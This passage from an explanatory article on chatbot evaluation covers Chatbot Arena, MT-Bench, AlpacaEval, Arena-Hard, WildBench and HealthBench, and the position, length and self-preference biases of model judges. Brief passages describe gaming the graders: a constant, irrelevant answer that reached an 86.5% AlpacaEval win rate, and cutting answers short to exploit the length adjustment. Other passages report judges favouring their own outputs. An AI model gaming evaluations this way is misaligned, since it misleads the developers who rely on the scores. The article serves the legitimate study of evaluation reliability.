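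The single score is least reliable for comparing a new version of a model with the one it replaces, which is often the comparison a developer cares about most. The estimated win rate between the two versions stays about 2.5 percentage points off, however many battles they have against other opponents. Bakshi and colleagues calculate that about 260 direct votes between the versions would typically bring the estimate within three points, and more direct votes would keep improving it.

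## MT-Bench and its successors: grading by a language model

Hired raters and public votes are too slow for a developer who often has to choose between several versions of a chatbot. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues, who also ran Chatbot Arena, proposed using GPT-4 as the judge. They wrote a fixed set of questions called MT-Bench, had GPT-4 grade chatbots' answers, and compared its judgments with people's. Later tests mostly keep this method but change the questions, the chatbot used for comparison, or the judge's instructions.

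### Eighty questions, 160 scores

MT-Bench has ten questions in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. Every question has a follow-up, to test whether a chatbot can hold a conversation and follow instructions. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up is "Rewrite your previous response. Start every sentence with the letter A."

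In the standard version, GPT-4 scores each of the two answers from 1 to 10, and a model's result is the mean of its 160 scores. In 2023 GPT-4 itself got 8.99, GPT-3.5 got 7.94, Vicuna-13B got 6.39 and LLaMA-13B, which had no fine-tuning, got 2.61.

The judge is an ordinary chatbot whose prompt tells it to be impartial and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It has to write a short explanation, then give its verdict in a fixed format that a program can read. The explanation lets a person check why an answer lost, which a vote on Chatbot Arena doesn't.

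### Three judging formats

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 score answers one at a time and also compare them in pairs. Because GPT-4 tends to favour whichever answer comes first, they ran each comparison twice, with the order swapped, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. They counted contradictory verdicts as ties.

The two formats gave similar results. The team converted GPT-4's single scores into wins and losses, and these matched its pairwise verdicts 97% of the time, excluding ties. GPT-4 therefore seems to apply a fairly stable standard even when it has no second answer to compare. But single scores produced more ties, so they are less useful for detecting small differences.

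The third format gives the judge a reference answer, which helps with mathematics. In one question, a customer buys books costing $280 in total. One chatbot answered $115 and another $295. GPT-4 judged $295 correct and wrote out the sum 100 + 90 + 90 = 295, although it got $280 when it solved the problem on its own. To reduce such errors, GPT-4 first solves each problem separately, and its solution is then added to the judging prompt. In 20 tests on ten mathematics questions, GPT-4 judged a wrong answer correct 14 times with the ordinary prompt, six times when prompted to solve the problem first, and three times with the reference. Because GPT-4 writes the references, this works only for problems it can solve.

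To grade an answer to a follow-up question, the judge has to see the whole conversation. The team first tried a separate prompt for each turn, but GPT-4 sometimes confused the two chatbots' earlier answers. One question asked for ideas for turning five artworks into experiences for children, and the follow-up asked for a plan for "your second example". One chatbot's second example was a painting by Dalí, and the other's was the *Mona Lisa*. GPT-4 marked the first chatbot down for writing about Dalí, because it had taken the second example from the other chatbot's answer. These errors became much rarer after the team put both full conversations in one prompt and told GPT-4 to focus on the second question.

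### How often GPT-4 agreed with people

To test the judge, Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models and recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare them. Each person judged at least 20 questions, which gave about 3,000 votes in all. For first-turn answers, the agreement rates were:

| Who is compared | Ties included | Ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and one person | 66% | 85% |
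| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| One person and the majority of people | 81% | 90% |
| Two judges choosing at random | 33% | 50% |

The figures with ties are lower partly because a third option makes chance agreement less likely, and partly because excluding ties removes the most difficult comparisons. GPT-4's verdict could be compared with a person's in 1,343 cases. In 859 of these, neither called a tie, and the published percentages imply that they agreed on about 730. In the other 484, at least one called a tie, but both did so only about a third of the time. Two people agreed on ties no more often than GPT-4 and a person did.

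GPT-4 agreed with a person's votes slightly more often than a second person did, but this could be because it sided with the majority. A fairer comparison is with how often one person agrees with the majority. GPT-4's agreement rate was five points below that rate when ties were excluded and 15 points below it when they were included. The majority rate is probably slightly too high, because each person's own vote seems to count towards the majority. On second-turn answers with ties included, GPT-4 lost its lead, agreeing with a person 66% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 67% of the time.

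Excluding ties also hides differences between judges. On about 3,000 Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4 agreed with users 87% of the time without ties, Claude 84% and GPT-3.5 83%. With ties included, the rates were 64%, 53% and 54%. The weaker judges more often gave inconsistent verdicts when the two answers were swapped, and these counted as ties. A version of Vicuna-13B that the team trained as a judge on 20,000 Chatbot Arena votes showed the same pattern, scoring 85.5% without ties, close to GPT-4, but only 56.8% with them.

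When a rater's vote differed from GPT-4's, the team showed the rater GPT-4's explanation. Raters called the explanation reasonable 75% of the time and were willing to change their vote 34% of the time. The explanations may have included something the raters had missed, but a fluent argument can also persuade people when it is wrong, as the example of the $280 books suggests.

### Easy pairs and close ones

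The 85% figure is an average over comparisons that varied widely in difficulty. GPT-4 and people agreed about 70% of the time on the most closely matched models and nearly 100% of the time on the most unequal ones.

Some of this increase does not depend on judges noticing the same flaws. As with Chatbot Arena's crowd and experts, two judges who both usually prefer the stronger model will often agree anyway. A weak model's mistakes also tend to be obvious, while the choice between two good answers may depend on taste.

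A developer usually wants to compare a new version of a model with the last one, or with a close rival. The 70% rate is a better guide for these comparisons than the 85% rate. A judge with 70% agreement can still identify the better model if its errors are random, because they average out over many questions. If it consistently favours one model's style, adding questions won't remove that bias.

### Why MT-Bench stopped separating strong models

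Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, tested how well MT-Bench could distinguish between 20 leading models from April 2024. They counted two models as separated if the 95% confidence intervals of their scores did not overlap. MT-Bench separated only 43 of the 190 pairs (22.6%).

One problem with MT-Bench was that GPT-4 had already scored 8.99 out of 10 in 2023, so later models could beat it by only about one point. Many of the questions were also easy for strong models, and a question that two models both answer well can't be used to tell which is better.

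The small number of questions made this worse. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of two points, the mean of 160 scores has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, or more if a model that does badly on a question also does badly on its follow-up. That's precise enough to distinguish GPT-4 from Vicuna-13B, but not two models that score 9.0 and 9.2.

MT-Bench still ranked the models in roughly the same order as Chatbot Arena, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. Rank correlation doesn't account for how uncertain each position is, so a test can score well on it and still be of little use for choosing between two models ranked next to each other.

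### AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval, also from 2023, uses more questions than MT-Bench and compares every model with one fixed opponent. Its 805 prompts come from several existing collections of instructions and have no follow-ups. According to Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard*, the first version compared each answer with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and used GPT-4, Claude or ChatGPT as the judge. According to the AlpacaEval package page, the developers had about 20,000 human preferences to check such judges against, including 650 examples each assessed by four people.

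Version 2.0 uses a GPT-4 model as the opponent and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) explains that the score is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model. If the judge gives the model's answer to one prompt an 80% chance of being better and its answer to a second prompt a 40% chance, the model's win rate on those two prompts is 60%. Because the opponent is fixed, a new model needs only 805 comparisons.

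Because the judge tends to prefer longer answers, AlpacaEval also publishes a win rate adjusted for length. *RainbowPO* (2024) reports that the adjustment raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. On the 20 leading models that Li and colleagues tested, the adjusted win rate had a correlation of 0.92. We would expect a lower figure there, because 20 good models are harder to rank than a long list that includes many weak ones.

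The prompts are a bigger weakness. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) point out in *WildBench* that they include questions such as "What is the capital of Australia?" and more than 20 requests for recipes, while only 6% involve coding and 3% mathematics. The choice of prompts can change which model wins. A version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 tuned with SimPO, a direct preference method, got a length-adjusted win rate of 44.7%, compared with 34.4% for the standard 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. The larger model did better on the harder tasks of both Arena-Hard and WildBench. The smaller model's win was probably real for simple requests, but misleading about its general ability.

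### Arena-Hard and how it picks prompts

Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena users. Most real prompts don't distinguish strong models well, so Li and colleagues built a system to find the ones that do. They began with 200,000 prompts and removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts. A program then sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics.

GPT-4 Turbo gave each prompt a point for each of seven criteria it met: being specific, being complex, having a real-world use, and requiring specialist knowledge, problem-solving, creativity and technical accuracy. The team discarded prompts with fewer than six points and topics with an average score below five. That left more than 500 topics. They picked 250 of these at random and took two prompts from each. Scoring all 200,000 prompts cost about $500.

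To check the method, the team applied it to WildChat, a different collection of conversations, and compared 250 selected prompts with 250 random ones. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.46 for the random prompts and 0.92 for the selected ones. The share of model pairs separated rose less, from 76% to 87%. Selecting prompts therefore mainly improved how accurately the benchmark ranked the models. Random prompts often produced confident differences between models that did not match people's votes.

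In Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from an early GPT-4 model and rates the difference on a five-point scale. Before judging, it writes its own answer to the prompt, and it judges each pair in both orders. Evaluating a model takes 1,000 judgements and costs about $20. A Bradley-Terry model turns the judgements into scores.

Li and colleagues evaluated the tests on separability, the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap, and on "agreement with confidence". The second measure scores a pair +1 if the test and Chatbot Arena both separate the two models and rank them in the same order, −1 if they separate them in opposite orders, and 0 if either does not separate them. The two measures should be used together, because a test that only measured answer length could separate models very well.

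| Test | Prompts | Separability | Agreement with confidence | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80, each with a follow-up | 22.6% | 26.6% | 0.90 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 805 | 83.2% | 82.5% | 0.92 |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.93 |
| Chatbot Arena | Fresh | 85.8% | – | – |

The agreement figures can't follow the written definition exactly. Chatbot Arena separated only 85.8% of the pairs, so no test could score above that if every undecided pair counted as 0. The 90.9% figure presumably leaves out some undecided pairs. Arena-Hard still does best on all three measures, though its lead over AlpacaEval is much smaller than its lead over MT-Bench.

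The paper's abstract reports a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard and human rankings. The team obtained that figure after adjusting both Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena for length and formatting, and using only Chatbot Arena's hard English prompts. The unadjusted correlation in the main comparison is 93.2%.

The result also depends heavily on the judge. On the same prompts and answers, the correlation was 0.95 with Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge, 0.77 with Claude 3 Opus and 0.71 with Llama 3 70B. Anyone who reruns Arena-Hard with a different judge can't assume the published correlation still holds.

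Stronger models soon scored well above the opponent, an early GPT-4. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* gives o1-mini, from September 2024, an average of 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means equal to the opponent. A second version followed in 2025. Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2*, a collection of published results, lists separate scores for hard prompts and creative writing. OpenAI's o3-mini has exactly 50, which suggests that it is the new opponent, while DeepSeek R1 has 57.4 and Qwen3-32B has 44. The creative-writing part addresses a fault in the first version, in which Lin and colleagues classed more than 57% of the prompts as coding or debugging.

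### WildBench's checklists

Lin and colleagues also built WildBench from real requests, but aimed for a more natural mix. They started with about a million WildChat conversations and kept only the last one from each device, so that no single user would dominate. Three language models rated the difficulty of each task, and the team dropped those that all three rated easy. They then drew a sample that matched the original mix of subjects, and people removed nonsensical requests, leaving 1,024 tasks. The average task, including earlier turns, is about 3,400 characters long, compared with about 400 in Arena-Hard.

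The main innovation is a checklist of five to ten questions for each task. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus drafted the checklists, and people reviewed them. For example, one user asked for a poetic essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit's effect on the world economy, with references to ancient Indian history. The questions for this task cover the essay's length, poetic language and historical references. GPT-4 Turbo receives the checklist along with the answer, but gives an overall verdict instead of adding up the items.

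WildBench has two scoring methods. WB-Score grades single answers from 1 to 10. WB-Reward compares each answer with those of three opponents, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 70B. A clear win earns 1 point, a narrow win 0.5, a tie 0, a narrow loss −0.5 and a clear loss −1. The published results give the average multiplied by 100. Llama 3 70B scored higher than Claude 3 Opus against GPT-4 Turbo (−19.0 versus −20.4) and Llama 2 70B (50.2 versus 46.3), but lower against Claude 3 Haiku (31.9 versus 34.3), so the order of the two models depends on the opponent.

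Lin and colleagues report that WB-Reward's correlation with Chatbot Arena's hard-prompt scores is 0.98 and WB-Score's is 0.95, compared with 0.91 for Arena-Hard. These figures cover only six models, so one misplaced model could explain the difference. Over all 14 models with results on every test, the correlations were 0.97 for WB-Reward, 0.95 for AlpacaEval's length-adjusted version, 0.94 for WB-Score and 0.93 for Arena-Hard. In a separate test, removing the checklists lowered WB-Score's correlation from 0.925 to 0.905. The checklists may therefore help a little with ranking, but their clearer benefit is to show readers the judge's criteria.

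### HealthBench and rubric grading

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, replaces the overall verdict with a rubric, a list of specific criteria that each add or subtract points. It has 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports a total of 48,562 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. The conversations are realistic but not records of real patients. Some are synthetic, and others come from people trying to expose models' weaknesses.

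The judge, GPT-4.1, checks each criterion separately and decides only whether the answer meets it. A program then adds up the points and divides by the maximum. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an open-source version of the test, illustrates this with a woman who is about to start insulin and is afraid of needles. Here is its rubric, applied to a good answer and to an invented worse one:

| Criterion | Points | Good answer | Worse answer |
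|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why she needs insulin | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Explains how to monitor her safety | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Addresses her fear of needles | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Tells her to consult her doctor about doses | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Makes up clinical information | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Is too technical | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total out of 22** | | **22 (100%)** | **8 (36%)** |

HealthBench scores each answer without comparing it to another model's, and its criteria weight each fault in advance, so the invented information lowers the score even if every other model's answer is worse. But physicians have to write the criteria, and a model gets no credit for a good point they didn't think of.

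### How reliable the rubric judge is

HealthBench has no equivalent of a correlation with Chatbot Arena. OpenAI instead compared GPT-4.1's decisions with 60,896 physician judgements on 34 criteria that several physicians had validated. The measure was macro-F1, which averages two F1 scores:

macro-F1 = (F1 for "met" + F1 for "not met") / 2

Physicians marked the criteria as met 77% of the time. A judge that always chose "met" would be right that often, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.44 because its F1 for "not met" would be zero. GPT-4.1's macro-F1 was 0.709. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, with both rates ranging from 55% to 75%.

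A rubric doesn't remove human disagreement. Physicians reached different verdicts in 22.5% of cases, even though each only had to judge whether an answer met one criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in how strict the physicians were explained just 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. Most of the rest was specific to the case. When a conversation lacked important information or contained an ambiguous question, the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high as when there was no such uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Filling gaps in the conversations might therefore reduce disagreement, but not by much, since these gaps explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

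*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test with a similar design, describes some of the difficult cases. An answer may be broadly sensible but only imply when a symptom becomes an emergency or which patients should avoid a drug. Physicians disagree about whether such an answer meets the criterion.

Absolute scores can also shift when the judge changes, as Zheng and colleagues had warned. Inspect Evals runs HealthBench with the smaller GPT-4o mini as judge. On the full test, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 22%, up from 16% in OpenAI's paper, while GPT-4o stayed at 32%. On a sample of 250 conversations, o3 scored about 51%, down from 60%. Sampling differences could explain a few points of o3's fall, but probably not all of it. HealthBench scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same judge.

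Comparisons with doctors need similar caution. In OpenAI's original study, physicians who wrote answers without AI scored 13%. Those who could start from answers by April 2025 models scored 48%, about the same as the models alone. Completeness accounts for 39% of the criteria, so the brief, correct reply a busy doctor might write will miss many points.

### What people use in 2026

MT-Bench is now mostly of historical interest as a ranking, since it could not separate the leading models even in 2024. AlpacaEval is still used in research on preference fine-tuning, where its fixed prompts and opponent let a team compare a small model with earlier results. For example, *SP^2DPO* (2026) used version 2.0 in January. But in May 2026, Beam's *tatsu-lab/alpaca_eval* showed no changes to the software for about a year. Wizwand's list of results on the second version of Arena-Hard has entries up to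 January 2026.

For general rankings of the newest models, Chatbot Arena's live votes have outlasted the tests meant to approximate them. In autumn 2026 Arena was still adding new models such as Gemini 4 Argon to its text leaderboard. Model judges are increasingly used to grade longer professional tasks, as in the GDPval-AA ranking, and to grade against rubrics.

HealthBench is in active use, although parts of it are close to their ceiling. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 with thinking scored 67.2% on the full test and 46.2% on the 1,000 hardest conversations, but 95.7% on the criteria that physicians had validated. In 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, on which GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 and physicians scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0. OpenAI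 built both the test and the top-scoring product, so an outside test would be stronger evidence of that lead.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reused HealthBench's criteria to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, and kept GPT-4.1 as the judge with its original settings. About 70% of the 41,180 criteria described something an answer should include, which gives longer answers more chances to score. OpenAI now adjusts scores for this. In LLM Reference's list of results from June 2026, the adjustment lowers GPT-5.6 Terra's score on the hardest conversations from 34.3 to 32.7 and raises GPT-5.6 Luna's, which wrote shorter answers, from 31.4 to 32.0.

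*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (November 2026) sets a condition for trusting its automated judge. Three senior physicians graded the same 159 answers as the judge, which passed if its macro-F1 was at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores or if its 95% interval included their average. This is a sensible standard for replacing a typical physician, though a judge that makes the same mistakes as the physicians could still pass.

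Rubrics are also used in training. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) cites a work on using rubrics as rewards in reinforcement learning, for tasks where no program can check the answer. As with a reward model, developers who train on a rubric would need different criteria, and preferably a different judge, to test the result.

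## Errors of model judges and how they are corrected

Adding more questions averages out a model judge's random mistakes, but not its consistent preferences. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues tested for four errors of this kind: favouring an answer for its position, for its length or because the judge wrote it, and accepting wrong mathematics. Their figures are now out of date because they describe GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1. The best judges of 2026 rarely accept wrong mathematics, but some recent ones still choose answers by position.

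### Position bias

Zheng and colleagues tested for position bias with pairs of answers that were hard to tell apart, which they made by having GPT-3.5 answer each opening MT-Bench question twice. They showed each pair to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude-v1 24%. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75% of cases, partly because of the label "Assistant A". Renaming the assistants raised its consistency to 56%, and most of the remaining bias favoured the second answer.

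To correct for position bias, MT-Bench judges each pair in both orders and counts contradictory verdicts as ties. Judging each pair once, in random order, takes half as many judgments. Suppose model A gives the better answer on 60% of prompts, but the judge decides on merit only 70% of the time and otherwise picks whichever answer comes first. Model A then wins 72% of comparisons if it always goes first and 42% if it always goes second. Random order gives 57% on average, and so does swapping, if each tie counts as half a win. Both methods remove the advantage of going first, but neither recovers the true 60%, because the comparisons that the judge decides by position contain no information about which answer is better.

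Current judges differ widely in position bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. They showed each MT-Bench pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was within half a percentage point of that. GPT-5.4 was off by eight points, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5 and the small Qwen 3 8B by 19, so it chose one position 69% of the time. Qwen 3 8B also almost always repeated its verdict when the order stayed the same, so repeating a test without swapping the answers would have made it look very reliable.

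Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of GPT-5.4 and several other models to keep the comparison even, so these judges might do better in normal use. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models which reason at length before answering are "almost immune" to position bias. However, that result comes from multiple-choice questions and tasks with several documents, not from pairs of chatbot answers.

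A judge can also flip often without favouring either side overall, if it prefers the left answer on some pairs and the right answer on others. In Norman and colleagues' tests, the median judge flipped on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of pairs from JudgeBench, a harder test. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest when the answers are close in quality, which is when a developer most needs a reliable verdict. Forcing a judge to pick a winner probably makes the bias worse. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges that could not call a tie flipped on 24% to 53% of pairs.

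A bias measured on one task also does not carry over to another. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 comparisons of summaries in which the order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict. In 794 of them, the model picked whichever summary came second in both orders, and in only one did it pick whichever came first. On MT-Bench, however, Norman and colleagues found that the same model was only four points from an even split. Anyone who relies on a judge therefore has to swap the order of the answers on their own data.

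### Verbosity bias and length-controlled AlpacaEval

Zheng and colleagues tested for verbosity bias with 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the new list in front of the old one, so that a list of five points became a list of ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time.

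A judge that notices blatant repetition may still overrate length in ordinary answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked chatbots to answer AlpacaEval's prompts in as much detail as possible or as concisely as possible. One of them was the GPT-4 model that AlpacaEval compares every chatbot against, so its normal win rate is 50% by definition. Asking for detail raised this to 64.3%, and asking for brevity cut it to 22.9%. Some of the shorter answers may have been less useful, but 41 points is a large difference to get from adding one sentence to the prompt.

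Their repair estimates how much of each verdict comes from length and removes that part. It uses logistic regression, which here predicts the chance that the judge prefers the tested model's answer to a prompt:

P(tested model preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(m + φ × tanh(d) + g))

The term m is the tested model's strength relative to the opponent, and g adjusts for the difficulty of the prompt. The term d is the length difference between the two answers in standard deviations, and φ is the size of its effect. The tanh function levels off, so the first few hundred extra characters matter more than the next few hundred. Dubois and colleagues fit the formula to the judge's verdicts, set the length term to zero for every prompt, and average the resulting probabilities to get the length-controlled win rate.

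Suppose m is −0.4, φ is 1 and g is 0, and the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the sum is 0.36 and the predicted chance of winning is 59%. Setting the length term to zero lowers the sum to −0.4 and the chance to 40%, so the tested model was ahead only because its answer was longer.

On the real leaderboard, the adjustment narrowed the GPT-4 opponent's range of win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. An older GPT-4 version, whose answers were little more than half as long as the opponent's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but the p-value for this gain is 0.07, so it could be luck. If the gain is real, AlpacaEval's judge favored long answers even more than Chatbot Arena's voters did.

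A developer could game the method by cutting a model's answers short wherever it was doing badly, so that the regression would attribute the losses to length and discount them. Dubois and colleagues therefore added a small penalty that keeps φ from growing too large. The adjustment also affects models that aren't manipulated this way, since a longer answer is sometimes better because it covers more, and the adjustment removes credit for that too.

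Controlling for length does not fix the other weaknesses of model judges. In 2024 Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues showed, in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, that giving the same answer to every prompt, unrelated to any of them, could reach a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, higher than any real model had at the time.

Verbosity bias may matter less with current judges. For all 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested on MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was practically zero (below 0.011). However, they used only one judging prompt, and a plain correlation doesn't hold quality constant. If the longer answers happened to be worse, a judge that overrated length could still show a correlation near zero. Padding an answer and asking for a new verdict, as Zheng and colleagues did, is a more direct test.

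### JudgeBench and wrong answers that look right

In the 2023 test of GPT-4's mathematics grading, a reference answer cut its failures from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20, but the test used only ten questions. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, built a larger test of whether judges can recognise a correct answer. They took difficult questions with answer keys and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. They kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and for each one paired a right answer with a wrong one.

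GPT-4o wrote both answers, so differences in style give a judge little help, and a judge can't favour its own work over a rival's. The team also dropped answers that had failed the automatic check only because of their formatting, since judges could have used the formatting as a shortcut. The final set has 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

Each judge compares every pair of answers twice, once in each order. It gets credit only if it picks the right answer both times, or once with a tie the other time. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a simple prompt and 56.6% with Arena-Hard's prompt, which tells the judge to write its own answer first. Both scores are better than random guessing, because a judge that flipped a coin each time would be right in both orders only 25% of the time. Tan and colleagues are therefore too harsh in describing the result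 as close to random guessing. A judge that always chose the first answer would score zero, and one that followed a consistent but irrelevant rule, such as choosing the answer with more commas, would score 50%. GPT-4o was still wrong or inconsistent on nearly half the pairs.

Norman and colleagues reran JudgeBench in 2026, but counted one verdict per pair. The two sets of scores can't be compared directly:

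| Judge | Right in both orders (Tan and colleagues) | One verdict per pair (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 25% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 66.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | – |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 80.9% | – |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | – | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning off | – | 96.4% |

The easier scoring method raised GPT-4o's score by ten points, which accounts for only a small part of the gap between it and the best judges of 2026. Those judges score close to the maximum, so JudgeBench probably can't separate the strongest ones any more. The benchmark has been public since 2024, and some of them may have seen its questions in training.

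Tan and colleagues also had the models solve the questions themselves. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of them, almost the same as its score as a judge, which suggests that a judge has trouble marking answers to questions it can't solve. The two scores differed more within individual subjects. GPT-4o was better at judging mathematics than at doing it (75% against 59%) but worse at judging code than at writing it (60% against 74%).

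Models also had particular trouble spotting their own mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on pairs written by GPT-4o but 44.8% on pairs it had written itself. This is probably because a model that makes a mistake while answering tends to miss the same mistake while judging. Favouritism can't be the reason, since both answers in each of those pairs were its own. Studies of self-preference have to separate these missed mistakes from a real bias towards the judge's own answers.

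### Self-preference

In 2023 GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own answers a win rate about 25% higher. But both also overrated some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues couldn't tell whether models favour their own answers, because they had little data and knew of no easy way to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

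In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether judges favour text because they recognise it as their own. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles and compare their summaries with those written by the other models and by people. Each model tended to choose its own. If two models compare their summaries of the same article and each favours its own, either at least one is overrating itself or they have different preferences. GPT-4 also identified its own summary in a pair with 73.5% accuracy.

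The team then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and self-preference rose roughly in line with recognition. They also labelled each summary with its source, sometimes falsely, before showing it to the judges. On one of the two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to favouring whichever summary carried their own name. The labels made no clear difference on the other collection, and Llama 2 did not respond to them on either. This is decent evidence that recognition can cause self-preference, but not that it usually does.

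In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether model judges are right when they prefer their own answers. They used mathematics, factual questions and code, where a program can check the answer, and looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model's answer is seldom the wrong one in the pair.

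The 86% figure may overstate self-preference, because a judge that got a question wrong might have favoured the same mistake from any model. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by replacing each of the judge's wrong answers with a wrong answer from another model and measuring how much less likely the judge was to choose it. On MMLU questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of being better, 19 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was 0.3 points.

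Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this control. The result held when the researchers used only replacements that made the same mistake as the judge. Earlier studies had therefore probably measured mostly poor judging of hard questions. A real bias remained in some models, particularly the larger Qwen ones, but the study covered older judges such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

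Self-preference is harder to study in open-ended answers because they have no answer key. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses verdicts from independent judges instead, and measures how far a judge's scores for its own answers exceed theirs. This method is only as reliable as those judges. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided the problem by using a task that has no correct answer and requires a choice rather than writing, so the judges had little style to recognise. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made each choice. Labelling a choice as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it.

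Hiding who wrote an answer is easy and worthwhile, but a judge may still recognise its own writing. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that self-preference in grading code was stronger when the judge identified the work as its own. It is safer not to let a model judge its own answers, although *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour other models from the same family.

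### Panels of judges

Combining judges from different companies should reduce the effect of each judge's bias towards its own company's models. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 as a judge with a panel of three smaller models: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On Arena-Hard's prompts, the panel's scores correlated with Chatbot Arena's at 0.92, compared with 0.82 for GPT-4's scores. The panel also cost about an eighth to a seventh as much. GPT-4 ranked another version of itself second among the models, while Chatbot Arena's voters ranked that version fourth.

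The panel also beat GPT-4 at deciding whether an answer to a factual question matched the reference. On one set of questions, its kappa with human judges was 0.76, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4. The prompt accounted for part of the gap, since telling GPT-4 not to "overthink" raised its kappa to 0.73. On another set, Claude 3 Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel it belonged to.

A panel of judges helps to the extent that its members make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority will be no more accurate than one judge. Three judges that all overrate length will agree on the longer answer, and their agreement may give false confidence. Voting lowers accuracy on questions that the judges usually get wrong. If each is right only 40%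 of the time, again with independent errors, the majority will be right about 35% of the time. For difficult mathematics, one strong reasoning model is likely to be a better choice than several weak ones.

### Judges trained for the job

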